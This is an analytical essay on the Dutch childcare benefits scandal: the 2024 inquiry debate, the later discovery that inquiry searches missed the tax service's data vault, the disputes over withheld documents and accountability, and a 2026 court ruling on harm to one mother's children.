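On the evening after the report came out, Omtzigt said on the talk show *Op1* that he would put the recommendations forward himself if the cabinet did not. But at the debate on 23 April, Nicolien van Vroonhoven spoke for NSC. She said the party owed its existence partly to this subject and that it supported all nineteen recommendations, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*.

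Van Vroonhoven would not promise to vote for a motion adopting the recommendations, because she first wanted a text that the whole house could support. NSC was then negotiating over a new government with the PVV, the VVD and the BBB. Stephan van Baarle of DENK asked whether the party would let the PVV weaken the recommendations, and Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie asked three times how she could support them and still leave her vote open. She had a point that a change of political culture needs broad support. But a party that makes its vote depend on agreement with others gives them a say in what it supports, and she criticised this coalition pressure in the same speech.

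NSC went further than the committee on profiling. Van Vroonhoven wanted agencies to return to random selection until the safeguards were in order. She also asked for a framework law for future compensation schemes, a week after parliament had narrowly adopted her motion for one.

Roelien Kamminga of the VVD supported the direction of the recommendations but did not want to adopt them unchanged before the cabinet had responded. She asked where the figure of €100 million came from, and whether a hardship clause might make extending equal treatment law unnecessary. Van Baarle answered that such a clause would not prevent an agency from using a discriminatory profile. He was right, because a hardship clause can soften a decision, but a person whom a profile repeatedly selects for checks may never receive one.

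Mpanzu Bamenga of D66 asked why separate judges would have ruled any differently from those at the Council of State. The Council's advisers had urged the cabinet to include a hardship clause, and its judges upheld the strict rule anyway, so the judges were hardly following their advisory colleagues. The Central Appeals Tribunal was separate from the Council and still left harsh reclaims in place. The committee reasonably argues, as a matter of principle, that one institution should not both advise on a law and judge cases under it, but there is little evidence that separating the two roles would have protected the parents.

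Van Nispen answered for the committee two days later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024). Asked why the warnings had reached politicians so late, he pointed to shame among parents and the distance between politicians and people who depend on benefits. He conceded that any time limit for objections was somewhat arbitrary and that scholars had criticised even a year as too short.

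He also defended the committee's warning that the same thing could happen again tomorrow. This warning was the most quoted part of the report but had the least research behind it, because the inquiry covered events only up to February 2021. Van Nispen gave recent examples of the same habits, while stressing that none compared with the scandal. One was from the first day of the debate, when parliament agreed to vote within days on a rent bill with some twenty amendments. NSC had backed that schedule shortly before Van Vroonhoven praised the idea of a week's pause. She told Van Nispen that his examples were inappropriate and asked him to stop. Luc Stultiens of GroenLinks-PvdA had offered better evidence on the first day. He noted that the student finance agency's fraud checks had discriminated indirectly, and that the Court of Audit had just reported that too many people on disability benefit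 still faced large reclaims.

### Where Omtzigt and the committee agree

In October 2021 Omtzigt had asked for a list of the laws the state had broken and the number of people affected. The inquiry supplied part of the list but not the numbers. It also confirmed his example of the fraud label. For a time, staff had instructions to apply this label to anyone with a reclaim above €3,000, which required no learning software.

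Neither Omtzigt nor the committee saw software as the main cause. The committee devoted one of its six conclusions to data and profiling, and the others to bad laws, the confusion of mistakes with fraud, failing legal protection, money, and parliament. NSC had already included constitutional review and the abolition of the benefits system in its election programme. The committee also supported Omtzigt's account of how parliament worked, finding that ministers had often wrongly reassured members who raised the alarm and that the scandal would not have come out without a few persistent members and journalists.

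Omtzigt and the committee differ more over parliament's own guilt. Omtzigt has aimed most of his criticism at ministers and officials who withheld information or admitted too little. The committee held the majority in parliament jointly responsible for the laws, regardless of what ministers had told it. Omtzigt had been a member since 2003, for the party that led the cabinet when both benefit laws took effect in 2005. The committee's criticism extends to that party and to the years when he sat in parliament for it, though this does not make his later work less valuable.

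### The cabinet's replies and what has changed

Much of what the committee wanted was already stated government policy. The committee noted in its answers to the Tweede Kamer that Rutte's cabinet had announced in January 2021 that it would abolish the benefits system, improve public services and act against discrimination. The committee mostly asked for greater urgency and more detail. In the April debate, Ceder had warned that a caretaker cabinet could offer little of political substance. The caretaker cabinet replied in June 2024 and the Schoof cabinet in December. By then, NSC was in government and held the interior ministry, which is responsible for the constitution.

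The three largest changes need new legislation and have not happened. In late 2026 childcare benefit is still an advance based on parents' own estimates. The Council of State still advises on bills and judges disputes under the resulting laws. Judges still cannot test an act of parliament against the constitution, and changing that will take years, because parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Two practices did end, the all-or-nothing rule and the use of nationality in the model, but both ended before the inquiry began. None of the three larger reforms had become law when Omtzigt left parliament in May 2025.

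## Withheld documents and the question of who answers for the harm

Two months after Omtzigt left parliament, officials at the benefits service realised that the 2024 inquiry might never have received files from the data vault (*datakluis*), a large store of old tax service documents. Parliament heard about it the following April. The issue brought Omtzigt back into the debate because it concerned his oldest complaint, that nobody can hold the state to account without its documents.

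Parents need their files to prove their losses, and members of parliament need internal notes to establish what a minister knew and when. In July 2026 Omtzigt extended the argument to other citizens. In an article that GeenStijl quoted, he wrote that if parents with a personal letter of apology from the prime minister still cannot see their papers, a citizen in a smaller dispute has no chance. There is some evidence for this. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, courts found in thirteen tax cases in 2025 that the judge had not received all the required documents. That is a small number, though, and it doesn't show whether the omissions were deliberate.

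### Three ways to get a document

Eelco Eerenberg, the state secretary for taxation, and Sandra Palmen, whose full surname is Palmen-Schlangen, explained parliament's right to information in *Antwoord Kamervragen over datakluis* (Eerenberg and Palmen-Schlangen, 2026). Article 68 of the constitution obliges ministers and state secretaries to give parliament the information it asks for, unless the interest of the state stands in the way. A single member can ask for a specific document. If a minister refuses, the remedy is political, since parliament can withdraw its confidence.

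The Parliamentary Inquiry Act of 2008 obliges ministers and officials to hand over the documents an inquiry committee demands. An official who deliberately withholds them commits a crime.

Citizens and journalists can request government documents under the open government act (Wet open overheid, or Woo), and privacy law lets people ask for the data an agency holds about them. Both rights depend on officials looking in the right place, because the person asking usually cannot know which records exist.

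### Palmen's memo

In March 2017, Palmen warned her superiors in a memo about the CAF 11 case that the tax service was treating parents wrongly. They did not act on it, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020. It shows that the service had a clear legal warning from its own staff two and a half years before the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. Without the memo, managers could more easily have claimed that nobody had seen the problem.

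Senior officials had to answer questions about the memo under oath, which led to a perjury complaint. GeenStijl reported that prosecutors did not bring charges. Perjury requires a deliberately false statement, so a witness who claims not to remember a memo is hard to convict, even when others can show that the witness received it. The decision not to prosecute leaves open whether every witness told the whole truth.

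### Old files in a closed store

When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, the tax service was far behind with deleting and archiving old files, and it could not catch up even with an extra year. In 2019 it moved many of them from shared network drives into a closed store, known as the vault. BDO (2026), the accountancy firm that investigated the vault for the finance ministry, found that the service wanted to keep staff away from outdated personal data without destroying records it might have to keep. The government told parliament about the vault in spring 2019.

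Software picked the files by age, and nobody looked at what was in them. The software replaced each file with a small HTML page that pointed to the original and let staff request it back. Nobody could search the vault as a whole. The departments that owned the files were supposed to sort them later, but many never did, partly because they did not know what they had put there.

The files in the data vault came from across the tax service, including the former customs and benefits departments, and some have nothing to do with anyone's work. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet heeft spijt van niet eerder delen terugvinden 'datakluis'* (2026) therefore overstated the contents when it described them as tens of millions of documents about the benefits scandal. The benefits department's own folders hold about 200,000 documents, but other departments' folders may also hold relevant material, since several departments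 were involved in fraud control.

The official counts differ too. BDO counted about 64 million files, while the Ministerie van Financiën's *Datakluis* (2026), the letter that accompanied BDO's report four days later, gave about 25 million. Duplicates may explain much of the gap, because the government's April letter to the Tweede Kamer mentioned both unique files and copies, but the ministry has not confirmed this. Of the 25 million, about 19 million were ready for indexing and at least 4 million needed unpacking first, mostly from zip files. The most useful figure for judging the inquiry is about 9.8 million, the number of files in the vault that are of the types officials searched for the committee.

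### The search that missed the vault

In February 2022 the inquiry committee demanded documents on fraud policy from 1992 to 2021. On 22 June a tax service employee wrote to the team collecting them that the employee's department had moved its pre-2014 files into the vault, and that relevant documents could well be there. The employee asked whether the team's search would find them. The team replied three months later but did not answer the question. The vault also came up at a coordination meeting on 23 June, but BDO found no mention of it in the minutes of the next two meetings.

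The team was short of time. It had narrowed its search of the network drives to about 700 folders, which still held 7.8 terabytes, and expected the first 3.7 terabytes to take about 60 days to index. It finished them in six days by indexing only PowerPoint, Word, PDF, Excel and plain text files. This excluded HTML files, so the search missed every pointer to the vault.

Leaving web pages out of a search for office documents is a reasonable way to save time, but ignoring the employee's question is much harder to defend. Each department had appointed administrators for its part of the vault, whom the team could have asked.

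BDO also examined a separate store of mailboxes and network drives from 1,020 employees who had been involved with benefits. Staff secured these after the finance ministry reported its own tax service to the prosecutors in May 2020. Nobody did anything further with the material, and the inquiry did not receive it from that store. It could matter more than the vault, because it contains the correspondence of the people who ran the system.

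Omtzigt had tried to prevent such losses. After one of his motions, the government designated a special archive for the affair, covering 2005 to mid-2021. The tax service had also promised in 2020 to stop destroying paper records. It lifted that ban in March 2024, just after the inquiry reported, because the ban conflicted with archiving law. It destroyed old audit files the same year. The state secretaries maintain that these files dated from before 2013, were past their legal retention period and fell outside the ban. The benefits service is still not allowed to destroy records.

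### Eight and a half months

In 2025 the tax service asked the benefits service to help clear out the vault, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's internal memo *Afronding inventarisatie/quickscan Datakluis Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). Staff at the benefits service then raised the alarm.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | Benefits staff e-mail their chief information officer that parliament may not have received everything |
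| Late July | Officials tell Palmen by telephone |
| 31 July | A written note goes to both state secretaries. Eerenberg's predecessor reads it on 8 August, Palmen on 17 August |
| Late September | Officials advise against informing the inspectorate yet |
| End of 2025 | Samples confirm that the vault holds files the inquiry should have received |
| 6 February 2026 | Ministry lawyers complete an analysis of the legal duties |
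| 7 April | New notes to the state secretaries confirm the failure |
| 15 April | The state secretaries inform parliament |

The government's explanation that it first had to find out what was in the vault does not justify the wait. In August 2026 the state secretaries still did not know most of the contents, yet they had informed parliament anyway. They could have sent a short letter in August 2025 saying that the inquiry's search had missed a store of files and that officials were checking it. Palmen and Eerenberg now accept that parliament should have heard sooner, and on 18 August 2026 they expressed regret.

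The September 2025 advice came to light later. *En maar blijven liegen*, an article on the opinion site Joop, reports on documents that RTL Nieuws obtained under the open government act. It describes a weekly meeting about the Information and Heritage Inspectorate, which supervises government archives and was keeping extra watch on the benefits service at the time. Officials advised leaving the vault out of a letter to the inspectorate and phoning it only once the matter became public. They already knew of folders with names such as "fraud" and "Appelbloesem", a childminding agency known from the scandal.

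The ministry admits that it should have told the inspectorate earlier. The inspectorate considers reporting desirable but not compulsory. Omtzigt called the withholding a deliberate cover-up. The documents support at least the word "deliberate" in the case of the inspectorate, because officials discussed whether to inform it and advised silence. On 4 December, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Openbaarmaking van documenten over de datakluis* (2026) announced a first release of documents about whether to share files from the vault, with further decisions to come.

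### Omtzigt's charges

In late July 2026 Omtzigt and Leijten, who had also left politics, gave an interview for NPO Radio 1's *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal*. Omtzigt accused the ministry of breaking the open government act and Article 68, and said it had probably committed a crime.

The government has admitted most of what is needed to support a charge of failing the inquiry. Eerenberg and Palmen wrote that the samples confirmed that there was information the inquiry should have received. Elsewhere in the same answers, they said its relevance was still unclear. The inquiry did miss some files, and the two statements can both be true only if the doubt is about how many and which ones.

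Omtzigt's other two legal claims are plausible but need more evidence. To show a breach of Article 68, someone has to match a document in the vault to a question from parliament that it would have answered. Omtzigt points out that members asked for the papers several times, so such matches seem likely. The same applies to requests under the open government act. The state secretaries concede that leaving out the vault may have broken both laws, depending on the request.

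The alleged crime depends on intent. The unanswered e-mail shows that the search team received a warning in 2022, but not that anyone decided to hide files from the committee, and the choice of file types has an innocent explanation. The silence towards the inspectorate in 2025 was deliberate, but it concerned a different body and came more than a year after the inquiry had finished, so it does not prove a plot in 2022.

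The government's account that officials came across the vault by chance is at best half true. Benefits staff seem to have recognised the problem during routine clearing-up, but the tax service had built the vault, told parliament about it, discussed it internally for more than two years and received questions about it during the inquiry. Some critics overstate the opposite case. Dijk (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk (SP) aan de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, said BDO had concluded that the service wrongly kept the vault out of sight, but BDO expressly drew no conclusions about anyone's conduct.

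Omtzigt also complained that governments publish awkward reports during the recess and wait for the criticism to die down. The cabinet sent BDO's report to parliament on 10 July, just after the summer recess had begun. The cabinet had received the final version on 6 July and had promised to share the results before the summer, so holding the report until September would have been worse. His complaint fits the earlier months much better than the July publication.

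### An investigation by its own subject

Omtzigt and Leijten objected that the ministry had commissioned the investigation into itself. They wanted parliament or the National Ombudsman to take charge, and they thought there was enough reason for the Rijksrecherche, which investigates possible crimes by officials, to step in. The ministry answered that it had chosen BDO because the firm had never worked for the tax service.

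That answers a worry about BDO's loyalties but not the problem of its access to witnesses and documents. The ministry supplied the list of people to interview, which grew from 22 names to 32, and its own vault team provided many of the documents. BDO could not compel anyone to talk, but 29 of those listed agreed to. It still published the 2022 e-mail and other damaging material, so the inquiry was not a whitewash. But a voluntary inquiry is poorly suited to establishing intent, which is now the main question. In September the ministry let members read BDO's drafts and the comments on them in confidence, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Vertrouwelijke inzage versies BDO-rapport Datakluis* (2026) announced.

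The cabinet also asked Senna Maatoug, one of the three members who completed the 2024 inquiry, to lead an outside committee on the contents of the vault, starting in October. The committee can see everything it needs, including confidential tax data, and can speak to parliament directly. Maatoug knows well what the inquiry lacked, but she will also judge whether the files change conclusions she helped write. The committee does not meet Omtzigt and Leijten's demand because the cabinet formally appoints it.

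Parliament debated the vault on 10 September, and three of the motions show how far members disagreed about the next step:

- Ergin and Dijk (2026), in *Motie van de leden Ergin en Jimmy Dijk over afkeuring uitspreken*, asked the house to express its disapproval of the incomplete delivery and the late warning.
- Moinat and Schilder (2026), in *Motie van de leden Moinat en Schilder over aangifte doen*, wanted the government to file a criminal complaint at once, since the ministry could not judge its own case.
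- Van Eijk and Grinwis (2026), in *Motie van het lid Van Eijk c.s. over de uitkomsten*, with members of the CDA and D66, proposed an independent follow-up into what happened to the warnings and which legal duties the service broke.

Parents must wait longer for their documents because the ministry will not finally settle requests until it knows what the vault contains. It stresses that the files do not affect anyone's recognition as a victim, because compensation starts from the parent's own account. This should reassure parents who want recognition, but it is less help to those who want to know why the service singled them out, or who have to show that a particular loss resulted from its decisions.

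### Resignations and prosecutions

Political accountability came sooner than any other kind, but it changed the least. Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that was due anyway. Within a year the same four parties had formed another government, again under Rutte. Voters knew about the scandal when they voted, so this was a democratic verdict of a kind. But they were deciding on every issue at once, and an election cannot establish which official ignored which warning.

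Nor has the ministry done so since. It once gave parliament thirteen examples of unlawful conduct by the tax service. When members asked in 2026 who was responsible for each breach, Eerenberg and Palmen referred them to earlier letters about when senior officials and ministers had known, and saw no reason for further research.

None of the officials or ministers responsible has so far faced a criminal trial. In January 2021, prosecutors decided not to investigate the ministry's complaint of May 2020, and the perjury complaint about Palmen's memo also ended without charges. In September 2026, a group of victims filed a new complaint over the vault, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026).

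Eerenberg refused to add a criminal complaint from the ministry while nobody had shown intent, and called such a step exceptionally heavy, Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reported. This reasoning is circular, since investigators with criminal powers are best placed to establish intent. They can still investigate without the ministry's complaint, because anyone can report a suspected crime and prosecutors decide what to do with the report.

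### One mother's children

The civil courts have recently gone further. In an interim judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother. According to *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026), the state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight years, and she lost her home twice. She later received almost €200,000 in compensation, all of which went towards her debts. Two of the children had received €8,000 each from the state's scheme for children, and the third €6,000.

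The state argued that its liability to the mother did not extend to her children. The court partly agreed. The rules on awarding and reclaiming childcare benefit protect the parent who applies, so breaking them does not automatically make the state liable to that parent's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

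The judges then found a separate, unwritten duty of care. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires authorities to weigh a child's interests in decisions that affect the child. These children depended on the family's income, and the state could foresee how years of reclaims would affect it, especially as the tax service also deducted the debts from other benefits. The state had paid too little attention to the children and had to compensate them.

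Omtzigt had pressed this distinction between damages and an allowance in 2021, and it applies here because the children's scheme pays a fixed sum by age. The ruling also shows that some families can establish the state's liability without documents from the vault, since the state had already admitted acting unlawfully towards the mother.

The court called the case exceptional even within the scandal and stressed that other children cannot rely on the judgment automatically. It has not set an amount of compensation, which will be difficult because it saw signs that other problems in the family had also harmed the children. It will hold a hearing on the next steps and has urged both sides to settle. Palmen's ministry was still studying the judgment in late November, and on 3 December Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions to the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank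 Den Haag*.
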